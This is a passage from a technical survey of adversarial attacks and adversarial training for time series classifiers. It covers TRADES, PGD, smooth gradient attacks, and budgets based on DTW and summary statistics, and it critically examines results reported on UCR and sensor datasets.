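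The Boundary attack was strong in the experiments of *TSFool* (2022), which presents an attack on recurrent networks. It changed 79.01% of predictions on average over ten UCR datasets, compared with 76.84% for PGD. Its perturbations were about a seventh the size of PGD's by one relative measure, but each took nine seconds to compute, while PGD took 0.13. Adversarial examples transferred from another model succeeded only 19.54% of the time in the same comparison. This supports Siddiqui and colleagues' criticism that the black-box tests of Karim and colleagues, which relied on transfer, were a weak form of attack.

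SIMBA is therefore the more informative black-box test here, since it works within the L∞ budget, but it is a general attack that was not designed for time series. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later introduced an attack that uses a tree search to find the influential positions in a sequence and estimates gradients only there. Against an LSTM on the UWave dataset, it raised the attack success rate from 19.3% to 27.3% and lowered the detection rate from 90.9% to 6.8%. An attack like this might find weaknesses that SIMBA missed. Later work did not always include black-box tests. Han, for example, tested a PGD-trained model on the UCR archive with white-box attacks only.

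### Robustness curves and clean accuracy

Siddiqui and colleagues plot robust accuracy for each attack at budgets from 0.05 to 0.3, in steps of 0.05. The strongest attacks reduce the undefended network's accuracy almost to zero. PGD training and TRADES both keep accuracy well above that, and TRADES networks trained with a larger 1/λ are generally more robust. The curves stop at 0.3, the training budget, so they don't show how quickly the protection fails against a slightly larger attack.

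The clean accuracies come as numbers (all in per cent):

| Training | 1/λ | Accuracy on training series | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with denoising layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 100.00 | 98.16 | 97.35 |
| PGD | – | 99.13 | 95.40 | 94.71 |
| TRADES | 0.01 | 99.49 | 95.63 | 97.93 |
| TRADES | 0.05 | 99.71 | 97.47 | 98.39 |
| TRADES | 0.1 | 99.42 | 97.70 | 97.81 |
| TRADES | 0.5 | 99.13 | 95.86 | 90.10 |
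| TRADES | 1 | 98.77 | 95.05 | 95.05 |
| TRADES | 5 | 96.02 | 90.10 | no result |
| TRADES | 10 | 92.99 | 88.61 | 87.46 |

On the 869 test series, the undefended network makes 16 mistakes, the PGD-trained network makes 40, and the TRADES network at 1/λ = 10 makes 99. The TRADES network at 1/λ = 0.01 makes 38 mistakes, although a penalty that weak should leave it close to the undefended network, and the network with ten times the penalty makes only 20. This difference of 18 mistakes is probably due to chance variation between training runs. If so, the 24 extra mistakes after PGD training are only modest evidence that it reduces accuracy on the test series. The drops in accuracy at 1/λ = 5 and 10 are too large to explain by chance.

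Denoising layers helped little. They lowered clean accuracy and robustness in the undefended network, and lowered both slightly after PGD training. With TRADES at 1/λ = 1, they left clean accuracy unchanged and improved robustness. Training also became unstable, and many networks with denoising layers failed to converge when 1/λ was above 1. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that a small loss of accuracy is tolerable on ImageNet, where an adversarially trained network is only about 35% accurate, but harder to accept when accuracy starts at 98%.

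They also report consistent results on several other datasets but give no numbers. Their main comparison shows only the best of seven settings of 1/λ for TRADES, while PGD training had no such parameter to tune. This may make TRADES look slightly better by comparison. They do not say whether they chose the best setting on the validation or test series.

### Why clean accuracy may fall

Zhang and colleagues start from a simple identity:

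robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Robust error is the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels under some change within the budget ε. A change of zero counts, so robust error includes the inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. The remainder is the boundary error, the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary.

A defence reduces boundary error by moving the boundary away from the data, but sometimes no boundary far from the data classifies accurately. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates between two classes in intervals of width ε. A classifier that labels every interval correctly has no ordinary error, but every input lies within ε of an interval with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has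 an error of 50%, with or without an attack. In this example, TRADES approaches the first classifier as 1/λ goes to zero and the second as 1/λ grows without limit.

Real data usually fall somewhere in between. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR10, robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. On MNIST, the same increase in 1/λ lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier. They recommend values of 1/λ between 1 and 10, and *SORA* (2026) still uses 6 for CIFAR10. On the pen trajectories, values in the upper half of that range lowered clean accuracy by eight to ten points.

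*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case where no training method can avoid the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label (+1 or −1) with probability p, for example 95%. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time once η is at least 3/√d. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the average.

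An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η can shift every weak feature's mean from +η to −η, or the reverse, so that they all point to the wrong class. For d = 618, the number of values in a pen trajectory, η would be about 0.12 and the necessary budget about 0.24, which is inside the 0.3 that Siddiqui and colleagues allow. (Neighbouring values in a smoothed pen stroke are far from independent, so the real data hold fewer separate pieces of evidence than this.)

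Accuracy and robustness conflict here. In 5% of the unaltered inputs, the strong feature disagrees with the label. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of those, so it follows the weak features in at least 80% of them. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is correct, the result looks exactly like one of the disagreeing inputs from the other class. The classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, and is now wrong when it does. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In general, if the strong feature matches the label with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p). Tsipras and colleagues also show that adversarial training of a linear classifier makes it rely on the strong feature, which gives 95% accuracy with or without an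 attack.

### When the cost is unavoidable

More data would not help in that example because the weak features come from unbounded normal distributions, so the same input can belong to either class. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a related theorem for data from mixtures of normal distributions. Except in one special case, adversarial training with any positive budget causes a fixed loss of clean accuracy, even with unlimited data.

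Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real classes often don't overlap. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Then a classifier can assign each input to the nearest class. An attacker who moves an input by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label does not change. This classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r.

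Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes in four datasets. After setting aside a handful of duplicated or very noisy images, they found gaps of three to seven times the usual budget. On CIFAR10, the smallest L∞ distance between training images of different classes was 0.212, and the usual budget is 0.031. They conclude that the trade-off on images comes from the training methods and is not inherent in the data. Their measurements cover only collected images, as they acknowledge, and closer pairs from different classes might exist outside the sample.

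Separated classes guarantee that a good classifier exists, but the model must also be flexible enough to represent it. A weighted sum may not be, as in the earlier four-step series, where the more robust weights gave up useful evidence. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) covers the opposite case, where any classifier is allowed. If the two classes' densities cross cleanly at the optimal boundary, adversarial training moves that boundary by at most a constant times ε when the boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε when it has corners. A small ε then reduces accuracy only slightly, even where the classes overlap.

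Morris and colleagues extend the result to finite data, but the number of samples required grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d). With ε = 0.3 and d = 618, this is a number with more than 480 digits. Real series occupy a tiny part of the space the theorem covers and surely need far fewer samples, but the theorem gives no practical guarantee for a dataset with 1,383 training series.

### When more data would help

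*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when the model can represent a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Its example is a weighted sum of three features with true weights (1, 0, w). The one training input, (0, 0, 1), determines only the third weight, and standard training picks the smallest weights that fit, (0, 0, w). Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct answer of 1, changes the smallest weights that fit to (0.5, 0.5, w).

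The new model was fit to extra correct data, but it gets the second weight wrong, which the old model happened to have right. For the input (0, 1, 0), the correct answer is 0, which the old model gives, while the new one gives 0.5. If most future inputs vary in that second direction, the extra data has increased the average error.

More data would fix this by determining the remaining weights. On CIFAR10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training narrows as the training set grows. They also tested robust self-training, in which a standard model labels unlabelled inputs and the robust model also trains on them. They proved that self-training removes the loss of clean accuracy in noiseless linear regression, and it improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR10. A sensor that runs all day produces plenty of unlabelled series,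 so the method might suit time series better than images.

Robustness also takes more data than ordinary accuracy. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describe two classes drawn from normal distributions in d dimensions, where a single example is enough to learn a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data. To learn one that withstands L∞ perturbations of a fixed size, every learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √d. The theorem behind *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) has a similar setting, in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but a robust one is hard to learn from limited data.

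Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy instead of lowering it when the training set is very small. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised clean accuracy when they trained on few images, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when they used the full datasets. Similarly, Fink and colleagues saw clean accuracy rise by 0.4% on their small set of CERN sensor data.

The training accuracies on the pen trajectories give some idea of which explanation applies. PGD training lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on test series but only 0.9 on training series. The network still classified nearly all the training series correctly, as one would expect if the problem were too little data. With TRADES at 1/λ = 10, accuracy fell by 9.6 points on test series and 7.0 on training series. More data of the same kind would probably not recover most of that loss. The heavy penalty may have hampered training,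 the network may have been too small, or some characters may lie too close together for a budget of 0.3.

Siddiqui and colleagues do not report the smallest L∞ distance between two series of different classes, but anyone with the dataset could measure it to test the last possibility. If the distance is above 0.6, Yang and colleagues' argument guarantees that some classifier labels every recorded series correctly and withstands attacks that use the full budget.

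## Smooth perturbations as training data: 128 UCR datasets

FGSM and PGD noise is often easy to see on a plotted time series, so an attacker who wants to avoid notice would choose smoother noise. In *Time series adversarial attacks*, Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) built an attack that produces smooth noise, then trained classifiers on the perturbed series. After this training, the attack no longer changed any predictions on 72 of the 128 UCR datasets. However, the smooth attack is weak, and they report no tests of the retrained classifiers against other attacks.

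### Where the sawtooth comes from

BIM takes many small steps, but its noise tends to have the same sawtooth shape as FGSM's. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *SWAP*, ran BIM on the UCR archive for 1,000 iterations with steps of 0.0005 and ε = 0.1. Where the gradient keeps its sign throughout, the noise reaches the limit after 200 iterations and stays there, so much of it ends up at exactly +0.1 or −0.1. Where the sign alternates between neighbouring measurements, the noise jumps by 0.2 from one to the next.

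A smaller ε would make the teeth harder to see, but Pialla and colleagues point out that it would also make the attack less successful, so they changed the attack's objective instead.

### The Gradient Method and its smooth version

Their first attack, the Gradient Method (GM), looks for the noise r that minimises

−μ · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + r) ) + α · ‖r‖₂

The first term rewards noise that moves the network's class probabilities away from those for the clean series. The second penalizes the overall size of the noise. The weights μ and α balance the two terms. The attack uses the full gradient, not just its sign, so influential time steps can change more than others.

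Nothing in this formula prevents a sawtooth, because the L2 norm ignores the order of the values. The Smooth Gradient Method (SGM) therefore adds a third term:

λ · Σ |rₜ − rₜ₊₁|, summed over all neighbouring time steps

Statisticians call this a fused lasso penalty. Suppose the noise on a series of 500 steps alternates between +0.1 and −0.1. Its L2 size is 2.24, and the absolute differences between neighbouring steps add up to 499 × 0.2 = 99.8. Noise that stays at −0.1 for the first half and at +0.1 for the second has the same L2 size, but its differences add up to only 0.2. The differences in a gradual climb from −0.1 to +0.1 also add up to 0.2. The penalty therefore discourages repeated movement up and down but does not distinguish a slope from a single jump.

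Pialla and colleagues set all three weights to 1 in their main experiments. The noise starts at random values, which the printed formula requires for the same reason as TRADES. According to Dong and colleagues, the method in practice simply picks one of the other classes at random and minimises the cross-entropy loss for that label. The random choice makes no difference with two classes, but with many classes the attack may target a very improbable class and fail where an easier target was available.

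Smooth attacks already existed for heartbeat recordings. *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (Shao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes one called smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP). It starts from PGD noise, replaces each noise value with a weighted average of its neighbours, and then adjusts the noise further to raise the loss after this averaging. Shao and colleagues also trained on a mix of SAP examples and clean ECGs. Pialla and colleagues' contribution was to try training on smooth examples across the whole UCR archive. Other attacks on time series instead limit the noise by a warping distance.

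### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Pialla and colleagues compared their attacks with BIM and with an attack from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest noise that makes the network choose a particular wrong class t. In the version for time series, it minimises

‖r‖₂ + c · max( largest other score − score of class t, 0 )

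where the scores are the network's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. If class t scores 3 and the leading class scores 5, the second term is 2c. It falls to zero as soon as class t catches up, and from then on the attack only has to shrink the noise. The weight c decides how much noise the attack will accept in exchange for a wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner search for a good c on every input, in 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each. In their tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but used more noise than necessary. Pialla and colleagues fixed c at 1 for every series and took the second most probable class as the target. This is much cheaper, and it probably weakens the attack.

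### How strong the smooth attack is

The experiments use InceptionTime, a convolutional network that was the state of the art on the UCR archive when it came out in 2019. GM changed more predictions than SGM on almost every dataset. Pialla and colleagues rank the four attacks by success rate, from highest to lowest, as GM, BIM, SGM and Carlini–Wagner. They conclude that sawtooth patterns and spikes help fool a classifier, so attacks that must avoid them succeed less often.

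Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same archive and the same kind of network, and added their own attack, SWAP. It is meant to raise the probability of the second most probable class just above that of the first, without changing the probabilities of the other classes. If a network gives its top two classes probabilities of 0.90 and 0.08, the targets would be about 0.47 and 0.51.

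| Attack | Success rate (%) | Average L2 size of successful noise |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 43.5 | 1.13 |
| GM without the size penalty | 44.5 | 1.25 |
| GM | 37.4 | 0.63 |
| SGM | 32.4 | 0.57 |
| SWAP with a size penalty | 52.3 | 0.54 |

SGM came last, although Dong and colleagues gave its smoothness term a weight of only 0.1. SWAP's success rate was 20 percentage points higher with slightly less noise, so SGM's low noise level does not explain its low success rate. GM did worse than BIM here, but Pialla and colleagues found the opposite. One reason may be that Dong and colleagues clipped GM's noise at 0.1 per time step, which the original attack does not do.

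Similarly, in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), 100 steps of SAP did much less damage to ECG classifiers than 100 steps of PGD.

SGM's supposed advantage is that its perturbations are hard to see. Pialla and colleagues measured smoothness by the average squared second difference of the altered series, (xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁)², which is zero for a straight line. SGM produced the smoothest series on average and BIM the roughest. In a plotted example from Beef, a dataset of food spectrographs, SGM's noise had the largest L2 norm of all the attacks, but it was the only noise the researchers could not see.

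They also trained a small network for each attack to tell altered series from originals, on sets with equal numbers of both, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was 62.0% for BIM, 56.5% for GM, 55.7% for Carlini–Wagner and 54.5% for SGM. BIM's altered series were clearly the easiest to detect, but the gap between SGM and Carlini–Wagner is too small to say much about smoothness.

Gu and colleagues disagree with Pialla and colleagues about which noise is conspicuous. In Gu and colleagues' analysis, the gradient usually keeps its sign over long stretches of a series, so a sign attack produces flat blocks, and they consider this slow-moving noise the visible part. But SGM's penalty favours flat blocks. Pialla and colleagues support their claim of visual stealth with plotted examples, so the question is still open.

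### Doubling the training set

For the defence, Pialla and colleagues computed an SGM version of every training series, gave it the original label and added it to the training set, doubling its size. They then trained InceptionTime on the enlarged set. Like Rathore and colleagues, they prepared the examples before training.

SGM's success rate fell on 122 of the 128 datasets and stayed the same on the other 6. It was zero afterwards on 72 datasets. Some of these zeros may come from small test sets. BeetleFly, for example, has only 20 test series, and an attack with a true success rate of 10% would fail on all 20 about one time in eight.

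Pialla and colleagues attribute the result to the attack, writing that "the strength of smoothed attacks is also their weakness". SGM's examples lie so close to the original series that the detector could hardly tell them apart, and a classifier needs to change little to handle them. This explanation is plausible, but it also limits what the result can show, because noise that lies further from the data, such as BIM's, tests a part of the input space that these training examples do not reach.

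### What a success rate of zero leaves open

The paper reports the retrained networks' results against SGM only. Pialla and colleagues also ran BIM, GM and the Carlini–Wagner attack on the undefended networks, but they give no results for these attacks on the retrained ones. Their abstract accordingly claims robustness only "against a specific attack". Han later tested networks trained on PGD examples against GM, among other attacks, but those results don't show how SGM-trained networks would do.

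A defence can fail badly against attacks its designers did not try. Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities. Distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded on every image. Carlini and Wagner note that an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, and a weak attack may give a useless one.

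SGM's objective makes a zero easier to reach than it may seem. BIM uses all the noise its fixed limit allows, whereas SGM has no limit and instead penalizes noise. With α = 1, each extra unit of L2 noise adds 1 to the objective, so adding noise helps the attack only where each unit lowers the classification loss by more than 1.

A two-class network might score the correct class higher by a margin of 0.8 on a series of 500 steps, with that margin shrinking by at most 0.9 per unit of noise. The cross-entropy loss for the wrong label cannot fall faster than the margin, so the best noise for SGM is none, and the attack fails. Yet noise with an L2 size of 0.89 can be enough to change the label. Spread evenly over the series, that is 0.04 per time step, less than half of what BIM could use at ε = 0.1.

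Training that flattens the network's response only slightly could therefore reduce SGM's success rate to zero while BIM still succeeds. An attacker could respond by lowering the weights α and λ. When Pialla and colleagues tried smaller values on the undefended networks for Beef and Car, SGM changed more predictions, and they recommend tuning both weights for each dataset. They do not report tuning them against the defended networks.

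The paper does not report the networks' clean accuracy after retraining. The attack success rate can't replace it, because it counts changed predictions, not wrong ones. If a network gives every series the same label, every attack on it has a success rate of zero. Constant predictions are unlikely to explain the results on 72 datasets, but if a network has lost some of its ability to tell classes apart, its predictions might well be harder to change, as those of the overfitted DiatomSizeReduction network were under FGSM.

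Pialla and colleagues also do not say whether they used fresh attacks in the final test. Their wording suggests that they did, since they write that it "becomes impossible to successfully perturb InceptionTime" on those 72 datasets. If they reused examples made for the original network, the zeros would be much weaker evidence. Their code is public, and they estimate that a full rerun takes about seven days on a single graphics card, so a modest amount of computing time could settle both questions.

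### Altered series that may belong to another class

Pialla and colleagues are unusual in testing whether altered series still fit their original labels. They began with a dataset of 20,000 digits written in the air, which people can read. SGM changed 82.9% of the network's predictions on this dataset, although the altered digits looked the same as the originals.

For a subset of the UCR archive, the study used a nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW to check whether altering a series changed its true class. This classifier gives a series the class of the most similar reference series. If it gave the altered series the same class as the original, the study treated the true class as unchanged.

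On most of the datasets, including FordB, Ham and Wine, the judge gave most series the same class before and after alteration. On EOGVerticalSignal, GunPointOldVersusYoung and MelbournePedestrian, it put every altered series into a single class. The paper's counts are inconsistent. It first mentions 22 datasets, then names 18 where the class stayed the same and 3 where it changed, a total of 21, and later reports that the class stayed the same on 19 of 23.

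The check is useful but rough. "A majority" allows almost half the series in a dataset to have changed class. The judge also makes mistakes, and the paper does not compare the judge's answers with the correct labels.

The three bad datasets also look odd. If small changes had really moved series across class boundaries, the altered series would probably land in several classes, at least in datasets with more than two. A mismatch of scale could put them all in the same class. For example, if the altered series were normalised and the reference series were still in raw units, the nearest neighbour of every altered series might be the reference series closest to zero. Pialla and colleagues do not discuss scaling and interpret the result as a real change of class.

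If they are right, training on such series teaches the network wrong labels. Suppose a machine is in state A when its average reading is below zero and in state B when it is above. A series from state A has an average of −0.05, and the attack raises every value by 0.08. The new average is 0.03, so the series now describes state B, but it keeps the label A. The training set also contains real series from state B with an average of 0.03, labeled B. The network is therefore trained to give different labels to nearly identical inputs, and whichever label it learns, it will be wrong on some real series.

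Smooth noise may be more likely to cause this than a sawtooth. A sawtooth largely cancels out when averaged over time, while SGM's smoothness penalty is zero for a constant shift and small for a slow drift. In many sensor recordings, the classes differ in their level and slow drift.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured this damage on images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used a handwritten-digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, on 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. They then edited digits within that limit until people read them as different digits. On the examples they made by hand, the network agreed with the human readers only 12% of the time, because its guaranteed stability made it keep the old answer after the digit had changed.

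The same thing could happen with a time series classifier. If an altered series really has moved to another class, a network that keeps the old label is wrong but counts as robust under the attack success rate. Testing for each kind of error separately would help, but training against both is harder. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), no method at that time improved a network's response to real changes of class while preserving its robustness to ordinary attacks. Pialla and colleagues call the possible change of class the main limitation of their work and suggest tuning the attack's weights or adding constraints to prevent it.

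## Perturbations measured by warping and statistics

Pialla and colleagues smoothed the noise but still treated a small L2 change as harmless. A group at Washington State University rejected that assumption in three papers from 2022. They argue that L∞ and L2 budgets measure similarity between time series poorly, and they replaced them with limits on summary statistics, DTW, and a smoothed relative of DTW. They report that classifiers trained this way resist FGSM and PGD, often with better clean accuracy. Their argument against norm budgets is partly right, but the evidence for their defences is weaker, because most results appear only as charts and some tests reused adversarial examples made for an undefended network.

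### What a norm budget gets wrong

Take the series X = (0, 3, 1, 0) and start it one step later, which gives Z = (0, 0, 3, 1). The shape is the same, but the largest change at any step is 3, thirty times an L∞ budget of 0.1. The squared differences add up to 0 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, so the L2 distance is 3.7. DTW instead fills in a grid of running costs:

C(i, j) = (xᵢ − zⱼ)² + min{ C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1) }

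The last cell of the grid contains the DTW distance. The best alignment matches step 1 of X with steps 1 and 2 of Z, step 2 with step 3, and step 3 with step 4, and the values in each of these pairs are equal. Step 4 of X also has to match step 4 of Z, which adds 1, so the total is 1 instead of 14. A sensor that starts recording slightly late produces this kind of change, which is very large when measured by a norm.

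Norm budgets can also be large enough to include series from another class. In *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) found that some series from different classes of WISDM, a set of accelerometer recordings of human activities, are no more than 2 apart in L2 distance. FGSM and PGD needed an ε of at least 2 to fool a network on more than 70% of the series. An attack with that budget could therefore turn one activity into another while adversarial training kept the old label. If ε is the usual limit per time step, the budget is even larger than this comparison suggests, because changing each of WISDM's 600 values by 2 gives an L2 distance of about 49.

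However, the closest pair between two classes may be an outlier, and a single mislabelled recording can produce one. Yang and colleagues excluded such cases when they measured distances between images, but the Washington State group does not report doing so. The budgets also differ from those in the group's training runs, which stayed below ε = 1 for FGSM and PGD because larger perturbations damaged the trained networks.

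The case for DTW as the replacement is weaker. Belkhouja and colleagues plot the SyntheticControl dataset so that distances on the page reflect distances between series, and the classes form tidier clusters under DTW than under L2, L1 or L∞. They also prove that the series within a given DTW bound include all the series within the same bound on the squared L2 distance, and present this as an advantage because the attacker can search a larger space. But every wrong-class series inside the L2 bound is therefore inside the DTW bound too. DTW can avoid the labelling problem only if the trainer uses a much smaller bound that excludes the other classes.

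Their own accuracy figures also cast doubt on whether nearness under DTW is a reliable sign that two series belong to the same class. If it were, a nearest-neighbour classifier using DTW should do well on the datasets they chose. It was 56% accurate on Epilepsy, against 95% for their convolutional network, and 75% on RacketSports, against 86%.

DTW also ignores some changes that matter. Moving a spike along a flat series leaves the DTW distance at zero, whether the spike moves one step or a hundred. In an ECG, an early beat can be a sign of an abnormal rhythm, but DTW would treat it as close to a beat that came on time. A budget based on warping assumes that timing has little to do with the class, which is true for some datasets but not others.

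### TSA-STAT: limits on summary statistics

The first framework, TSA-STAT, comes from Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*. It limits how far an attack may move a list of statistics S₁, S₂, … computed from each channel:

|Sᵢ(X′) − Sᵢ(X)| ≤ εᵢ for every statistic i

The attack doesn't search for noise to add. It looks for coefficients that transform the series:

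X′ = a₀ + a₁·X + a₂·X²

Each coefficient has a separate value for every time step and channel, and the squaring is elementwise. Gradient descent adjusts the coefficients to reduce the sum of two losses. One is a version of the Carlini–Wagner loss, which falls until the attacker's chosen class scores 20 points higher than every other class. The other is the sum of the changes in the statistics. The limits εᵢ are therefore targets for the optimiser, and nothing clips the series if its statistics exceed them.

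Belkhouja and Doppa prove that such transformations reach more adversarial examples than added noise does. The higher-degree terms don't help an attacker who targets a single series, because a₀ alone can turn X into any other series. The proof assumes that the added noise is a constant that cannot depend on X, and this restriction matters only when an attacker wants one transformation for many series. A fixed noise pattern then adds the same values to every series, while the a₁ term changes each series in proportion to its own values. In their tests of such universal attacks on WISDM, polynomials of degree 1 or more worked better than a constant, and degrees above 2 brought little further improvement.

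The choice of statistics is more of a problem, because it was based on which ones are easy to preserve rather than which ones determine the class. Nine candidates, including the median and the autocorrelation, were tested on part of WISDM, and those that the optimiser could hold close to their original values were kept. These were the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how heavy their tails are).

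The root mean square adds almost nothing to the mean and standard deviation, since its square equals the squared mean plus the variance. None of the statistics on the final list depends on the order of the values. The series (0, 1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1, 0) have the same mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. Two of the six classes in SyntheticControl, one of the datasets in their experiments, are rising trends and falling trends. An attack could reverse a rising series and produce a genuine falling one while satisfying every constraint exactly. Autocorrelation, which they dropped, measures how each value relates to earlier ones, but it is also the same for a series and its reversal.

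The attack may not do this in practice. Belkhouja and Doppa plotted original and altered series from WISDM and another activity dataset, HAPT, on a two-dimensional map that places similar series close together. The TSA-STAT examples were usually at least as close to their originals as the PGD examples were. Belkhouja and Doppa do not report checking the labels as Pialla and colleagues did.

A statistical constraint makes more sense when it has a physical basis. *Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning*, a later overview of the group's work, describes a version of TSA-STAT for wearable sensors. When a sensor slips or rotates on the body, the values on each axis change, but the total acceleration over the three axes stays roughly the same. Changing the individual axes while holding that total fixed gives training examples that resemble real use.

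### Training on TSA-STAT examples

Belkhouja and Doppa used nine datasets: ChlorineConcentration, SyntheticControl, CBF, the three Cricket gesture sets, HAPT, WISDM and the pen trajectories Siddiqui and colleagues had studied. Their classifiers were small networks with one or two convolutional layers, far simpler than the ResNets and InceptionTime networks in the earlier experiments. They repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

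Networks trained on FGSM, PGD or Carlini–Wagner examples gave little protection against TSA-STAT. On WISDM and HAPT, the attack produced the target label at least 70% of the time in most settings. It was less successful on SyntheticControl and ChlorineConcentration, and on ChlorineConcentration it did about as well as FGSM. Examples made for one convolutional network also fooled other kinds of networks, though unevenly. An LSTM assigned the target label to 89% of the examples on CBF but only 5.7% on the pen trajectories.

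Training on TSA-STAT examples did not reduce clean accuracy overall and sometimes raised it. Accuracy rose from 90% to 97% for one network on SyntheticControl, and from 83% to 96% for another on ChlorineConcentration. Training on FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner examples tended to lower clean accuracy, and FGSM lowered it most. Belkhouja and Doppa attribute the drop to wrong labels, which may be the cause, but they did not test this directly. Perturbations too large for these small networks to fit would also lower accuracy.

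The paper reports no FGSM or PGD attack on a network trained with TSA-STAT, so the experiment does not show whether this training protects against those attacks. The paper argues that if another attack were stronger than TSA-STAT, training on it would also protect against TSA-STAT. This doesn't follow, because the attacks search different sets of series. A network could resist every change of up to 0.3 per step and still fail on a larger change that preserves the mean.

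The only outside attack they tried on their defended networks was that of Karim and colleagues, and the networks resisted it. This was an easy test, because that attack often fails to find any adversarial example. They also derived a certified bound on the shift in the mean, below which the network's prediction cannot change.

### DTW-AR: searching along a random alignment

The second framework, DTW-AR, looks for adversarial examples that are close to the original under DTW. Belkhouja and colleagues list two drawbacks of the obvious method, putting Soft-DTW, a version of DTW with usable gradients, into the Carlini–Wagner objective. Each gradient step has to fill in the whole T × T grid, and the search follows the single best alignment, so it returns one adversarial example where many may exist.

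They therefore pick an alignment path P at random before the attack starts and keep it fixed. The distance along that path is just a sum over matched pairs:

dist_P(X, X′) = Σ d(xᵢ, x′ⱼ), over the pairs (i, j) on the path P

Computing dist_P takes a number of operations proportional to T. DTW is the minimum of dist_P over all paths P, so any series within a given upper bound on dist_P is also within that bound on DTW. Paths that match a few steps of one series with very many steps of the other produce badly distorted examples, so the attack avoids the corners of the grid.

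If the random path matches step 10 of the original series with steps 12 and 13 of the altered series, the attack pulls both values towards the original value at step 10. In a test on the heartbeat dataset ECG200, the best DTW alignment between the original and the altered series gradually shifted to match the chosen path. Different paths also usually led to different examples. On five datasets, 87% to 100% of the examples made from one series were distinct from all the others, depending on the dataset and how strict the comparison was.

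The full objective has a further term:

classification loss + α₁·dist_P(X, X′) − α₂·dist_diag(X, X′)

Here dist_diag is the distance along the diagonal path, which matches each time step in one series with the same time step in the other and so corresponds to the Euclidean distance. The minus sign favours examples farther from the original in Euclidean distance, which steers the attack towards examples that FGSM or PGD would miss.

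As printed, this formula can give a gentle warp and a spike ten times as high the same score, so it does not keep the spike small. The group set both weights to 0.5 in its attacks. Suppose the path matches an altered value z with an original value of 1, while the diagonal matches it with an original value of 0, and d is the absolute difference. The two distance terms then give 0.5·0 − 0.5·1 = −0.5 when z = 1, and 0.5·9 − 0.5·10 = −0.5 when z = 10. The published algorithm also has no step that checks the DTW bound. The examples may well have been close to their originals, but Belkhouja and colleagues give no DTW distances to confirm this.

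### Training on DTW-AR examples

The main experiments use five multichannel datasets: AtrialFibrillation, Epilepsy, ERing, Heartbeat and RacketSports. Charts for the other multichannel datasets and for single-channel ones show similar results.

Norm-based training also offered little defence here. An LSTM with ordinary training gave the attacker's chosen label for 65% to 98% of examples made for a different network, and PGD training lowered this only to 55% to 93%. However, some of these networks were poor classifiers to begin with. The LSTM correctly classified only 26% of the unaltered AtrialFibrillation series.

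For the defence, they compared DTW-AR training with training on random warps, made by deleting some time steps and stretching the rest back to the original length. The figures below are accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, DTW-AR training | Random warps, DTW-AR training | DTW-AR examples, random-warp training | DTW-AR examples, DTW-AR training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
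| AtrialFibrillation | 40 | 42 | 38 | 29 | 82 |
| Epilepsy | 95 | 98 | 93 | 26 | 96 |
| ERing | 94 | 96 | 90 | 43 | 99 |
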